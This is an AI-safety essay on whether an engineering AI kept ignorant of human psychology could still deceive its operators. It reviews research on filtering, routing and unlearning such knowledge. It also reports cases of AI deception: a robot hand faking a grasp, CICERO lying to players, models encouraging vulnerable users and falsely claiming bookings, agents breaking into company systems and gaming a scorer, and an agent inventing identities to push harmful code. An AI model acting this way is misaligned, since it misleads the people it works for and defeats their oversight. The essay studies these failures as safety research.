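A builder who uses real engineering material after all will find information about people in nearly all of it. A code comment might read "temporary fix, do not remove", which shows that its author expected somebody to remove it. A screwdriver's handle is sized for a human hand. The foot, as a unit of length, is based on the human foot, and medical researchers study large numbers of mice because they want to cure human diseases.

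Even simulations carry some information about people. Experts in each field helped choose the contents of The Well, a large collection of simulations that supplied much of Walrus's training data. An AI that studied the collection could notice that it includes exploding stars and mixing fluids but leaves out countless other possible systems. From this it would learn something about what physicists find interesting, though not much about how they think.

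The written paper is far more revealing. The study of mixing fluids by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues is about as impersonal as a subject can be, and a careful learner could still infer a good deal from it:

| In the paper | What a learner could infer | Kind of human model |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment starts when a barrier slides out, which disturbs the fluids | Experimenters can't put one liquid on top of another without some disturbance | Physical limits |
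| A graph identifies its lines as blue and green | Readers have eyes and can usually tell these colors apart | Bodies |
| The team had only five detailed simulations for its main tests | Such data costs these people a lot of time or money | Typical wants |
| The team kept one simulation back for the final test | Researchers know that testing on familiar data can mislead them | Typical beliefs |
| A note explains that "experiment" always means a laboratory experiment | The authors expect some readers to misunderstand the word | False beliefs |
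| The authors repeat many times that the model never saw laboratory data | They expect doubt on this point and want to overcome it | Persuasion |
| Stuart Dalziel, one of the authors, also worked on earlier experiments that the paper cites for the explanation it supports | Researchers return to their own earlier ideas | Particular people |
| The authors work at institutions in Britain, France and the United States | Organizations in different countries share work and credit | Institutions |

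The table covers every kind of human model on the ladder described earlier except statistics of behavior, and a few thousand papers would provide those too. To explain why a paper about turbulence includes the note about the word "experiment", a learner has to represent a reader who believes something false and a writer who anticipates this, which is theory of mind.

Whether an AI makes these inferences depends on its training task as well as its data. Knowing that the authors are worried about doubters helps a model predict the next word of the paper, but it doesn't help a model that learns only to predict the fluid. Builders could therefore reduce each paper to its measurements and give the AI a table of densities, times and thicknesses. This would remove most of the information about people, but it would also remove the reasons for choosing the barrier, the explanations that failed, and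 the warning about early times, which teach an engineer how to do the next experiment. The builders would also have to decide which measurements to keep, and their choices would again reflect what people care about.

A few remaining traces might not matter much. Knowing that people care about mixing fluids does little to help an AI fool a particular reviewer. But an AI that worked out from thousands of papers what makes reviewers doubt a result would have learned what Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep from it.

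### A result that would settle the question

Researchers could test this by training two large models with the same amount of computing. One would learn only from proofs, simulations, measurements and programs it wrote itself, and the other from the same material plus ordinary human text. Both would then get the same hard engineering jobs, perhaps including designing a scanner in a realistic simulator. The simulator, and later a real instrument, would score the results. To pass, the restricted model would have to come close to the general one on several jobs that its builders hadn't prepared it for.

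Researchers would then have to measure what the restricted model knew about people. They could show it simple records of technicians acting on out-of-date gauge readings and count how many examples it needed before it predicted such mistakes. Quick learning alone wouldn't show that it already had a model of minds, since the small learner in the self-play experiment also picked up new patterns from a few examples. They would also need a comparison task of similar difficulty that didn't involve minds. If the model learned both tasks at the same rate, its training had probably taught it little about people in particular, whereas much faster learning on the technician task would show that it had already learned something about people.

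Success on both counts would show that Garrabrant's STEM AI is possible at that scale. Failure at the engineering job would be harder to interpret, because the model might only have needed more computing or better simulations. Shah's view would be stronger if restricted models kept falling further behind unrestricted ones as both grew. Scoring is a problem for both sides, because researchers who turn "build a good scanner" into a number that a simulator can calculate have already done part of the open-ended work themselves. The test would therefore also have to include jobs in which the AI chooses what to measure.

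## Whether knowledge of people can be removed and the removal checked

A team that wants an engineering AI that doesn't model humans could start with the data and methods that produce a general model and remove whatever is about people. Researchers have become fairly good at removing chosen knowledge from language models, mostly to keep it from anyone who might build a weapon. They have removed subjects such as virology, medicine, Spanish and discussion of AI, but no published experiment appears to have removed psychology.

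### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes chosen material before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had another language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then clear the harmless ones, but the strictest version skipped this step and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

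The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder form of a test of this biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models this biology with 300 million tokens of text in 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose protections were added after training.

The method relies on most documents being unrelated to the forbidden subject. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the listed terms. A list for psychology would have to include words like "want", "believe" and "trust", and few documents would pass.

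Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents might help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep knowledge of biology. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to classify it, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. The filter hides the medical tokens and leaves the rest of the document. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The model that never saw the hidden tokens scored near chance on medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology.

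A similar classifier could probably learn to distinguish a beam under stress from an engineer under stress. But an engineer might write, "We added a second valve because operators kept forgetting to close the first." Hiding the part about people would also hide the reason for the second valve.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Some facts of psychology are precise, such as the results of a particular memory experiment. But a general sense of what people want and what will reassure them is probably more like a tendency, because a model can pick it up almost anywhere.

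Filtering out text about AI comes somewhat closer to the problem. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from stories of rogue machines to behave like them. They flagged about 9% of their training text, including discussions of AI and stories about fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model without it. They then had this model and an unfiltered one choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in various scenarios, such as whether to make a successor AI loyal to its developers or to itself. On the main set of scenarios, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%.

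Adding text worked better than removing it. When Tice and colleagues kept the original data and added invented documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. This result supports teaching an AI good conduct rather than keeping it ignorant. It doesn't show that the AI knows less about people, since the researchers measured what the models chose and removed only material about machines.

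### Routing knowledge into a part that can be deleted

A filter lets through whatever its labels miss. Gradient routing is meant to address this by controlling where in the network each kind of knowledge ends up. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the error in its predictions. Gradient routing lets a given piece of text adjust only certain parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. One version, called "Expand, Route, Ablate", adds spare neurons, steers the unwanted material into them during training, and deletes them afterward.

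Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this and used it to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They proceeded as follows:

1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model read an article labeled as biology, they let only the reserved part change.
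3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network in the ordinary way.
4. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

At the same level of general knowledge, this model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, but it required about 5% or 6% more computing.

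The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved part also learns from related unlabeled text. Once that part has learned some biology, for example, training on an unlabeled biology passage mostly changes that part too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one of their models, they routed only the word "California" to a chosen spot and found "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Texas" there as well.

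Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model still learns from text that should have been labeled for removal but wasn't. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish, deliberately leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. The unlabeled text came to 144 million tokens, but the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of that amount. Larger models retained less by this measure, though the largest in this test had just 64 million parameters.

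Absorption would help a team remove knowledge of people, because the team could never label every sentence that contains some. But if the reserved part absorbs whatever is related to people, it may absorb the reasons behind many engineering decisions, and deleting it would delete those reasons too. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge. They hope routing will do less of this harm than filtering would.

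The method has since worked on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave models of up to 5 billion parameters separate removable modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the data. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on everything else. This is encouraging for subjects with fairly clear boundaries, such as nuclear physics.

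*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it addresses a different problem. It freezes a finished model and routes unintended behaviors from later training into small add-ons. Deleting an add-on removes the behavior but leaves any knowledge of people that was already in the frozen model.

### Unlearning after training

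Unlearning would suit a team that already had a good general model and couldn't afford to train another. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), needs a sample of text to forget and a sample to keep. The team trains the finished model further so that unwanted text produces meaningless activity inside it, while other text produces the same activity as before. The model then does very badly on the unwanted subject.

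But the knowledge returns quickly. Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from models in different ways, then trained the models on data that was half biology. They measured how long each took to predict biology text as well as a model from which biology had never been removed.

| How the researchers removed biology | Training steps until it returned | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
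| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Routing and deletion | 350 | 92 million |

Rathi and Radford found a similar gap with medicine. Their largest unlearned model started out much worse at medical text than the model trained without the medical tokens, but it needed about a thirteenth as much retraining. It had scored poorly mostly because it couldn't use the medical knowledge it still contained.

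*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) lists manipulation among the dangerous skills that models can learn from their training data. It argues that popular kinds of safety training barely change a model's parameters and only hide such skills, so they can reappear even by accident. It also proposes a more robust unlearning method, which did significantly better than earlier ones on several models and tasks. A team could try this method on knowledge of people, but would first have to decide which text the model should forget. For manipulation, that text might include a lot of advertising and diplomatic writing, as well as plays such as *Othello*.

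### Whether theory of mind comes apart from other abilities

Removing a network's knowledge of psychology would be easier if its theory of mind were stored in one place that did nothing else. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for such a place in several open language models. They tested the models with puzzles like one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. A model with theory of mind predicts that Sam will tell a friend she has found chocolate.

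The researchers identified the parameters that mattered most for solving these puzzles, excluding any that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, because changing those would have damaged the model's general language ability. They replaced the values of these parameters with the average of the other parameters around them. In some models, changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters (80,000 in a model with eight billion) made the puzzle scores fall sharply. Changing parameters at random had no such effect.

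The damage extended beyond theory of mind. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but they became worse at copying long sequences they had just read, and most scored lower on a broad exam covering many school and university subjects. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the mechanism these models use to track each word's position in a text. In models that track position differently, they found no small group of parameters whose alteration caused the same harm, and one of those models even improved at the puzzles.

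The experiment probably damaged something more basic than theory of mind. To answer the question about Sam, a model has to keep track of the bag's label and its contents without confusing them, which takes accurate reading as well as a concept of belief. The experiment doesn't prove that these two abilities are inseparable, because the researchers altered networks that were already trained and tried only one way of finding the parameters to change. They also reported, for each model, the change that lowered the puzzle scores most.

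In an engineering AI in particular, the ability to reason about machines probably overlaps somewhat with the ability to reason about people. If a sensor sticks and a pump controller keeps filling a full tank, an AI looking for the fault has to track both the real water level and the level the controller has on record, and predict that the pump will follow the record. If the controller were instead a technician who last checked the gauge an hour ago, the same reasoning would predict the actions of a person with a false belief. An AI that couldn't reason this way at all would be bad at finding faults in machines, but this ability doesn't include most of human psychology, such as knowing that the technician is embarrassed about an earlier mistake and won't want to check again.

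Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, ask whether an AI could have the benefits of theory of mind without the emotions and social pressures that produce it in humans. They think it unclear whether anyone can coherently separate theory of mind from the rest of human thought. They are interested in adding theory of mind to machines, but a team trying to remove it would also have to decide where it ends.

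### How removed knowledge comes back

An AI can regain removed knowledge by reading. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions that are hard for a layperson but easy for one who has the right scientific abstract. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they had lost the facts but could still use them when supplied.

Circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's processing of unwanted text, did stop models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But circuit breaking alone soon lost its effect when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and no combination of defenses worked when they both retrained a model on the subject and gave it the abstracts.

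These experiments test resistance to someone who wants the knowledge back, such as a criminal with a copy of the model. The operators of an engineering AI wouldn't deliberately teach it psychology, and a project's plans, comments and test requests might never add up to 92 million tokens, the length of roughly 700 novels. That is a reason to favor filtering and routing as protection against accidental relearning.

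The comparison may be too optimistic, though. In that test the model had to recover a whole subject, while an AI could mislead an engineer after learning a few of her habits. Rathi and Radford also found that, even with filtering, larger models could recover medical knowledge with retraining that was a smaller share of their original training. Their largest model was still far smaller than any that could perform a pivotal act.

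An AI can also infer facts that no single document contains. Radford and his colleagues saw a mild case in 2019 with GPT-2. They trained it on English documents, a few of which contained stray French phrases, and it learned some basic French. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested the idea directly by training a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris.

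The invented documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues had this kind of effect on behavior. The researchers wrote them to match one set of scenarios, but also tested the model on 1,503 others that the documents didn't cover. It made misaligned choices in 6% of these, compared with 40% for the ordinary model, so it had learned something general from the documents.

An engineering AI could learn about people from far more than stray phrases, since nearly all technical data contain traces of the people who made them. A filter can remove a sentence about forgetful operators, but it can't easily hide that every plant built after a certain year has a second valve, an alarm on the first and a lock on the cabinet. A good reasoner might conclude from these features that operators were forgetful.

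### Christiano's objection to hiding facts

Christiano made a general argument against this kind of secrecy in 2021. He feared that an AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a human would say, because this is easier to learn than honest answering. Suppose the operators ask whether a reactor part is sound, and the inspection records are wrong. An honest AI that knows the records are wrong says so, but an AI that predicts the people judging it gives the answer they would reach from the records. Both earn the same reward whenever the records are right. One way to try to prevent the second kind is to give the AI too little information to predict anyone.

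Christiano expected information about how humans think to leak, because human artifacts reveal something about it and about which concepts come naturally to people. An AI that predicts its judges can use this information, while an honest AI may have no use for it, so training could favor the predictor or something between the two. He thought a moderate leak might be fine, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

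Hiding facts also can't block every route to this failure. An AI might learn to translate its own picture of the world into the human one, and then report only what fits the human picture. Training gives it the information it needs to do this, because every approved answer shows how humans see things. To withhold that information, the operators would have to stop asking it questions.

He also distrusted any plan that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting more sophisticated. He called this "security through obscurity", a term from computer security for protecting a system by keeping its design secret. Specialists prefer a system that stays safe even if everything but a key is public. One reason is that the owner can replace a stolen key, which people can't do with their psychology once an AI has worked it out.

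Christiano wanted methods that work even if the AI has a good model of humans and of its own training. He conceded that hiding information defeats the particular arguments he had made for why honest answering is hard to train, and said he might return to the idea if everything else failed. Later experiments partly address his concern about leaks, since routing kept more than 99% of the unlabeled Spanish from having any effect. They don't address his worry about growing sophistication. The leak shrank as the models grew, but these were models for children's stories, and none of them was searching for clues.

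### Measuring what a network knows about people

A team that had removed an AI's knowledge of people would want proof that it was gone. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant described what he wanted to check in terms of mutual information. This is a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

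The sum runs over every pair of values that *X* and *Y* can take, and *p* is probability. Let *X* be whether a certain engineer reads appendices, with even odds, and let *Y* be whether a switch in the AI's network is on. The mutual information is one bit if the switch is on exactly when she reads them, zero if the switch is unrelated to whether she reads them, and about 0.53 bits if the two match 90% of the time.

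Nobody can fill in the probabilities for human psychology as a whole. That would require many worlds in which people think differently, and training the AI again in each to see how its network changed. There is only one humanity, and if *X* has only one possible value, the fraction in the formula always equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is zero even for an AI that understands people perfectly.

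Garrabrant has suggested "logical mutual information" for such cases, but he hasn't finished a definition. The idea relies on uncertainty about things that are already fixed. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the thousandth digit of π may reasonably give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance. In the same way, a reasoner with limited time could be uncertain about human psychology. Logical mutual information would then be, roughly, how much looking inside the network improves that reasoner's guesses about people. An exact definition would have to specify the reasoner, how much time it gets and what it knows at the start.

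Christiano recast such proposals as a game in which an adversary, usually another network, tries to extract the forbidden facts from the AI's internal states while the AI works. Training changes the AI until the adversary fails.

This can work when the facts vary. In a similar test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers, using routing to keep the digits 0 to 4 out of half of those numbers. Then they trained a separate program to redraw every picture from that half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur each time. The failure was evidence that the half held little information about those digits, because the program had no other source of information about which picture to draw.

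The same experiment suggests that filtering training data may not remove the knowledge it targets. An ordinary network trained on only half the digits produced a compressed code that was still good enough to redraw the other half, which the network had never seen. The strokes in a 7 and a 9 are also useful for drawing a 1 and a 4. Likewise, a network that has learned about controllers, records and stuck sensors may contain much of what another program needs to describe a mistaken technician.

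With psychology, the adversary can know the answers without getting them from the AI. Suppose it answers 90% of a set of questions about people correctly after looking inside the AI. If it already knew people well, it might have scored 90% without looking, so the score isn't evidence of what the AI knows. Training the adversary on questions about people makes this worse, because it learns the answers itself. The team could use a weak adversary that knows nothing and has little time to learn. But if that adversary fails, the AI may still have the knowledge, stored in a form too complicated for the adversary to read. Training that rewards the AI for defeating the adversary would push the AI toward storing it that way. Christiano was put off the approach mostly by his other objections, though he remained interested in whether some version of it could work.

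A team could get around part of this by inventing people, say 1,000 engineers, assigning their habits by coin toss, and scattering hints about them through the training data before filtering. The adversary couldn't know the results of the coin tosses, so anything it recovered above chance would have come from the AI, and the team could calculate the mutual information in the ordinary way. This would measure how well the filter keeps out facts about individuals, but not whether the AI had learned general facts about people from its other data, such as that engineers get tired.

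Questioning the AI directly can give misleading results. O'Brien and colleagues found that a program could score 46% on their multiple-choice biology test by picking the longest answer, when guessing would give 25%. They had to discard questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Looking for a concept inside the network can also mislead. Rathi and Radford's filtered models knew almost no medicine, but a simple probe of their internal activity could still tell medical words from others nearly as well as in an unfiltered model, probably because the models could tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. So a probe that detected "this is about people" would not prove that the AI understood them.

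Relearning speed is a better test, since it revealed biology knowledge remaining in the unlearned models within 50 steps. A team needs a comparison model that never had the knowledge, so that it knows what slow relearning looks like. Shilov and colleagues could make one for biology by filtering Wikipedia. For psychology, the team would need a capable model that had never learned about people, which is what it is trying to build.

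## Whether an AI ignorant of psychology can still deceive or manipulate

Suppose a team built a capable engineering AI with no models of people. It designs turbine blades, and its training rewards it for making them light. The operators also want the blades to last for years, so they run each new design on a test rig for 100 hours. An engineer then reads the AI's report and approves or rejects the blade. The AI proposes a very light blade that will crack after about 150 hours.

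### The steps of a deception

To get this blade approved by deception, the AI needs an objective that conflicts with the operators'. It has to recognize that something checks its work, predict the check, produce a result that passes, and keep its account consistent afterward. What it has to know about people depends on whether approval is based on the rig's results or the engineer's judgment.

| Step | If the rig decides | If the engineer decides |
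|---|---|---|
| Having a conflicting objective | Nothing about people; the reward left out durability | Nothing about people, for the same reason |
| Registering that something checks the output | Nothing; some designs come back rejected | Nothing; a rejection looks the same whoever sends it |
| Predicting the check | Nothing; the AI learns that the rig stops at 100 hours | Statistics of behavior, such as which reports she has approved; typical beliefs, if the report is of a new sort |
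| Producing what passes | Nothing; materials science is enough | Typical beliefs, to make a weak argument sound strong; her own habits, to put the weakness where she won't look |
| Staying consistent | Very little; drawings, weights and test logs have to agree | Typical beliefs and particular people, to keep track of who has heard what; institutions, if a regulator investigates |

The AI needs no psychology to get past the rig, but the engineer still ends up with a false belief about the blade because she trusts the rig. Deceiving her directly takes more, though a record of her past decisions might give the AI part of what it needs.

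Ignorance of psychology probably hinders a deception most in its last step, when the AI has to keep up its story under questioning. Suppose the AI's report contains a false claim, and each follow-up question has a 5% chance of exposing it. The claim survives 20 questions about 36% of the time and 50 questions about 8% of the time. If the AI knew what the engineer already suspected and could lower the risk to 1% per question, the claim would survive 50 questions about 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an AI ignorant of people would find it easier to get one bad design approved than to keep up a story for a year. Unfortunately, one bad design could still do harm without any further deception if, for example, it were a blade that cracked only after testing had ended.

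### Selection by a judge who makes mistakes

Training can produce the same result without the AI reasoning through these steps. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. A program worked out a reward function that explained these choices, and the robot trained to score well on it. In one task, the robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

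The system did contain a very thin human model, since the reward function predicted which clip a person would prefer. It could do this from statistics of behavior, without having to represent eyes, depth or a mistaken belief. Evaluators preferred movements that looked like a grasp, so training made those movements more common. The researchers solved the problem without changing what the robot knew, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

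*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) mentions a case that involves even less psychology. Researchers let digital organisms copy themselves and eliminated the variants that copied fastest, using a safety test in which no person judged the organisms directly. The organisms came to play dead during the test.

Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. Park and colleagues include any regular pattern of behavior that creates false beliefs and serves some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. A definition that requires planning would exclude both cases. The difference matters to operators when they improve the check. The simulated hand's trick stops working once the white lines are there, and finding another takes more training, whereas an AI that plans could change its approach immediately. Keeping an AI ignorant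 of people makes it harder for the AI to plan against them, but doesn't stop training from selecting behavior that misleads them.

In the framework Carroll and colleagues use, an AI has an incentive to influence a person if its actions can affect its reward through that person. If the engineer's approval sets the reward, this incentive exists no matter what the AI knows about engineers. If the rig sets the reward, the AI has no such incentive to influence her, although it can still exploit the rig's 100-hour limit. Carroll and colleagues add that a system with little power to influence people will probably have little incentive to try. Ignorance of psychology should therefore weaken the incentive by making influence harder, but not remove it.

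They also describe an alternative in which the AI chooses its actions using a deliberately inaccurate model of cause and effect, where its outputs have no influence on certain parts of a person's state, such as her beliefs. The AI could then know a good deal about the engineer but would plan as if nothing it wrote could change her mind. This might give some of the protection of ignorance with fewer drawbacks, if developers could get it to work in a powerful system.

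### Bluffing from the rules of a game

Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed human players into folding. It learned mostly by playing against copies of itself. A program can derive bluffing from the rules of the game, without nerve or the ability to read faces.

Say there is $100 in the pot, and a player bets another $100 with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Her opponent can fold or pay $100 to see the cards. Paying wins him $200 if the hand is worthless and loses him $100 if it isn't. If one bet in three is a bluff, paying brings him on average

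⅓ × $200 − ⅔ × $100 = $0

so he can't profit by paying more often or by folding more often. If she bluffed less than this, he could safely fold every time and her best hands would earn nothing extra. If she bluffed more, he could profit by always paying. The right amount of bluffing follows from the size of the pot and the bet.

When the poker AI Pluribus bluffs, the deception is mild, because everyone at the table knows that a bet may be a bluff. Pluribus also starts with knowledge that an engineering AI wouldn't have, since the rules of poker specify what each player can see, which moves are available and what everyone is trying to win. An engineering AI trying to deceive its operators would have to find out what they can see and what makes them stop a project.

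AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, learned to feint. It sends troops toward a place it isn't going to attack, which works because players can't see the whole map. It beat 99.8% of active human players, according to Park and colleagues. But AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human games, so it may have picked up some of its feinting from people.

Knowledge of people clearly matters for CICERO, Meta's program that plays the board game *Diplomacy* by negotiating in ordinary language. Meta tried to make it honest, partly by training it on a "truthful" subset of its data. But in one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England to defend it, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. On another occasion, a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, and it told a player it had been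 on the phone with its girlfriend, an excuse that poker theory alone would not produce.

### What knowledge of people adds

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained fairly small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model played a therapist, and some users gave better ratings if it encouraged their drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. A developer who read 30 random conversations would have about a 55% chance of seeing none with such a user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change.

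In this experiment, the model still targeted susceptible users when the researchers didn't tell it that those users were gullible. Any cue that correlated with better ratings was enough, which weakens the case for relying on ignorance as a safeguard. An engineering AI could similarly learn that reports filed under "maintenance" pass more often than reports filed under "new parts", without knowing that the person who reads the maintenance reports is tired.

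In another setting, a richer understanding of people helped the model manipulate them. Users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, and the lying stopped. But the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This tactic depends on knowing that bad weather can put people off a trip. An AI without such knowledge would have had fewer options once the researchers had blocked the lie.

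Language models also played the users in these experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid evaluators about factual and coding questions. A model usually knows nothing about its particular evaluator, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many people share. Hiding the operators' identities and habits from an engineering AI would protect them from manipulation tailored to them as individuals, but not from manipulation that exploits these shared weaknesses.

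*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment in which conversational agents with hidden objectives, but no instructions on which tactics to use, steered users toward harmful financial and emotional decisions. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Some effects lasted at least a week, and people who saw such messages repeatedly recovered less well. It also found that a person's vulnerability depends on the wording and the situation, so a manipulator may not need to find someone gullible.

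An AI that knows nothing about people would be bad at emotional appeals, but it may still influence them through authority. An AI that has designed excellent blades for a year will have earned the engineer's deference, and it can benefit from that deference without knowing what deference is.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, measures how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how much people's beliefs or behavior change. Ignorance of psychology should mainly affect the second. Training could still give an ignorant AI some manipulative habits, but the AI would be poor at choosing the ones that suit a new person or situation.

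### Persuasion by volume

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI persuades people when it is clear what is going on. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. In a test with real money, AI increased donations to charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

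The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very closely. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Human persuaders who relied on stories or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

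This is awkward for people who hope that ignorance of psychology makes an AI unpersuasive. A blade designer could send the engineer 40 pages on alloys and vibration, and she might approve the blade because she can't answer all of it. On the other hand, the AI systems in the study learned from human text and knew what British voters care about. An AI that didn't know this might produce 37 true facts that move nobody. (An engineer does care about alloys, so this is less of a comfort in her case.)

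Operators could limit the length of the AI's reports and the speed of its replies, since such limits removed the AI's lead over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on people's opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading offers operators little protection, because an engineer only has to stay convinced until she signs the approval.

### Break-ins and false identities

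Two incidents in July 2026 show the difference outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, coordinating over several days on an unauthorized message board. In a separate test, disclosed in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer software maintainer to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

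Ignorance of psychology would do little to stop an AI from breaking into a computer system. An AI can find a flaw in a program by trying things, and the flaw works the same way whoever wrote the program. Knowledge of people would still help a little, for example in guessing which precautions a busy administrator skipped. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in the OpenAI test also tried to trick the automatic scorer into accepting cheats. The scorer was a program, so that attempt at deception didn't require a theory of anybody's mind either.

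The false identities, by contrast, required knowing that people trust a second opinion. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the agent first researched the project's maintainers, then had one invented person vouch for the code and another thank him for his independent review. An AI without that knowledge might still have submitted the harmful code, but it would hardly have thought to invent a reviewer.

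Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI called the deception "a by-product of pursuing the task", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). This supports the proponents' view that knowledge of people is dangerous even in an AI with an ordinary assignment, because the AI may use whatever it knows. But AISI had deliberately switched off some safety filters, and it wasn't sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. All the agents had also learned from human text, so we can only infer what an agent ignorant of psychology would have done in their place.

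### Learning about people later

An AI may not stay ignorant of psychology. Shah worried that a system far beyond human ability, if it had goals, would have a reason to study people and could do so quickly.

The 2017 robot experiments give a rough idea of how little evidence an AI can need to build a narrow model of a judge. OpenAI taught a simulated robot that began with random movements to do a backflip, using about 900 comparisons that took one evaluator less than an hour. An engineer who approves or rejects 20 parts a day makes 900 decisions in nine working weeks. A backflip is much easier to judge than a turbine blade, and OpenAI had built the program to learn from such comparisons. But the program was tiny by present standards, and language models have regained far broader knowledge after developers removed it.

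Garrabrant answered that nobody should rely on such an AI forever. That helps only if the pivotal act requires less ability than working out what the operators are like. Shah accepted that the world might not need the most intelligent AI possible. But Garrabrant's Jupiter plan might require one far beyond human level, and neither man had a good way to estimate this.

The argument also depends on the AI having goals beyond its task. Shah called this reasonable to worry about but perhaps not to assume. An AI whose only goal is to finish the blade has much less reason to study the engineer, though it might still study her if that helped.

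A monitor of the sort Garrabrant wants might also catch an AI that began to think about people, if the operators could respond before the AI learned enough to deceive or manipulate them. An alarm on the first day would be very useful if that learning took three months, but if it took ten minutes, the AI might act before the operators read the alarm.

Shah was more hopeful about AI that people oversee throughout its training, because it might come to really try to do what they want, which would make greater ability less alarming.

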